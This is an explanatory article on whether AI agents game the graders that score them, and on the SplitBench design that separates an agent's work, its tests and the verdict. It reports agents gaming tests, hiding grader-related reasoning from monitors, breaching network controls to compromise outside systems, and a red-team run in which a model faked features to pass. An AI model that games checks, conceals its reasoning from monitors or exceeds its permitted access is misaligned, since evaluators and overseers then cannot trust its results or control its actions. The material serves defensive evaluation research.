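It is also the best evidence so far that models tailor their work to what they think a grader wants. But the researchers planted those beliefs, and the o3 versions had no safety training, so the results don't show how often a released agent guesses the criteria of a real benchmark and works towards them.

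Anthropic has also looked for awareness of a grader in its models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor found it in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model says that reasoning about grading had only modest effects on behaviour but is worth watching. Digital Applied (2026), a secondhand summary of the system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5, gives a figure of about 24% for coding environments with a high risk of gaming. We would expect the most awareness in those environments, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

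### What a transcript can prove

A transcript is strong evidence of what an agent did, such as opening a file that contains the answer. It is much weaker evidence of the agent's motives, whether it seems to show an intent to cheat or the lack of one.

An agent may seem to write nothing about the grader only because the reviewer didn't recognise the words it used. Late in training, o3 used terms such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was judging it, and the researchers found these only after extensive manual reading. Training could also teach a model to leave out whatever a grader might dislike, because graders could see the written reasoning of some recent OpenAI and Anthropic models during training, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The review mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of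 the consequences, which included evidence that the reasoning was still useful for monitoring. Still, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among Anthropic's most capable at controlling what its reasoning contains, and treats this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

An agent that writes about the grader isn't necessarily gaming it. A careful programmer who wonders what the tests will check may then handle more unusual cases, which is what the evaluator wants. Models also tend to consider many possibilities at length. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports rarely being able to conclude with confidence that a model made a choice because it recognised a test, even when the model discussed the test at length.

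### Separating the work, the tests and the verdict

Evaluators can also design the grader so that an agent's intentions matter less. The usual weak point is that a grader has to run the agent's code, and many benchmarks run it in the same place where they decide whether the agent has passed, so the code can interfere with the decision.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to keep the grader out of the agent's reach. BenchJack, an automated auditing system, got almost full marks on nine of ten well-known agent benchmarks without doing any of the tasks. And in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past network controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face while searching for material related to their tasks.

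Their defence, SplitBench, separates the agent's work, the running of tests and the grading. The agent works in one environment. When the agent stops, SplitBench copies the files the agent changed into a fresh second environment, where the tests run its code. A separate program called the Oracle holds the expected answers and gives the verdict.

In one SplitBench example, the agent has to extend a small scripting language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` returns every second letter, "ace". The original test runs the expression and checks the result in the same environment. In SplitBench, the second environment receives only the expression, runs it with the agent's version of the language, and returns the output. The Oracle then compares that output with "ace". A message from the agent's code claiming that every test passed has no effect, because the Oracle only compares values.

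The agent's code receives the expression at this point, but it can't pass it on because the second environment has no network access and SplitBench destroys that environment after each test or small group of tests.

Only the hidden test data, such as expected answers, and the random seed that the evaluator picks for each run have to stay secret. Some tests use the seed to generate their inputs. Everything else can be public, including the grading code. Cryptographers design ciphers on the same principle, so that an opponent who knows the whole method still needs the key to decrypt messages.

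Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents convert existing tasks to this format, with one agent doing the work and another looking for ways to break it. They converted 180 of 202 tasks, 68 from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 112 from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects. The median cost was about $10 per task. Most of the other 22 tasks needed something SplitBench can't grade from a set of files, such as a running server or a speed target.

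SplitBench tested whether its new graders were fair by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt the tasks, then grading the same files with both the original and new graders. The graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In five of the disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In twelve, the agent had changed or added test files, which the original grader used and SplitBench replaced. The comparison leaves out seven attempts that SplitBench wrongly refused to grade. Counting them all as disagreements would lower the rate to 98.2%.

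SplitBench has one weakness that the agreement rate doesn't reflect. It checks the requested feature properly, but for 87 of the 112 tasks it still relies on the original test program's report on features the agent wasn't asked to change, and an agent's code could falsify that report. Most DeepSWE tasks come with many tests of these other features, and converting them all would have taken a lot of work.

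### What informed attackers could still do

Houlamy and colleagues then told Claude Opus 5.5 to get passing verdicts without solving the tasks. It attempted each task twice, once knowing only how SplitBench works and once also having the task's grading code. It never had the hidden data.

| Result | Without the grading code | With the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
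| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because the original tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed by faking the required feature | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a mistake in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Passed because of a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is encouraging, but the test had limits. Houlamy and colleagues told the attacker not to break out of its container or attack the surrounding systems, and the model's own safeguards stopped another 53 attempts. The original graders accepted 230 of the 429 attacks that the converting agents had written earlier. SplitBench rejected all 429, but this is less informative because rejecting them was a condition for accepting a conversion.

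The two columns also show roughly how much hiding the grading code helps. The attacker got through weak tests in 20% of its completed attempts when it could read the code and in 10% when it couldn't. The comparison isn't clean, because the safeguards stopped more attempts when the attacker could read the code. The original tests are also public, so the attacker may have remembered some of them.

In one task, the agent has to count the tokens in a dataset and write the number in a file, but the test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file. SplitBench copies this test without fixing this weakness. In at least 34 of the 180 tasks, the tests accepted work that didn't solve the task.

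SplitBench also can't detect how the agent's code produced its output, so the three faked features passed. Reviewing the transcripts could catch them. CAISI suggests that if agents often break a benchmark's rules, a model should check each attempt and automatically fail any that break them. Houlamy and colleagues would leave that decision to a person, since the agent writes much of its own transcript and could mislead the reviewer. The scanners' high false-alarm rate is another reason to prefer a person, at least until the reviewer model has done well on that benchmark.

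### Why answers are easier to hide than criteria

An evaluator can keep an expected answer secret by never putting it anywhere the agent or its code can reach. This works whatever the agent believes or intends, and outsiders can check it by inspecting the design. Success criteria are harder to hide because a capable agent can infer many of them from the task statement, which has to explain what to do, and from its training data, which is full of tests and rubrics for similar work. Even inside a container, an agent can guess that a grader will try an empty input or look for a warning about lost data.

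Hiding an answer protects a test only if finding the answer is about as hard as doing the work, and some answers are easy to infer. The attempts to guess Cybench's secret strings always failed because there were so many possible strings. In CORE-Bench, where the answer might be one of a few colours, agents sometimes guessed correctly. Two of the three faked features passed because their tests checked for results, such as a rejected input or a blocked call, that the attacker could predict from the task and the grading code.

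SplitBench's designers therefore assume that the attacker knows how the grader works, and rely on task writers to create tests that only real solutions can pass. This is harder to do for benchmarks such as sudo L7, whose rubrics cover judgement and honest reporting. Those rubrics have no single correct value for an Oracle to withhold, so they stay secret only until models learn what the graders tend to reward. The effect of that depends on how complete the rubric is. An agent that works out a rubric covering nearly everything a good engineer would care about has learned much of what the benchmark is meant to measure, but if the rubric covers only four qualities out of ten, the agent also learns which six it can neglect.
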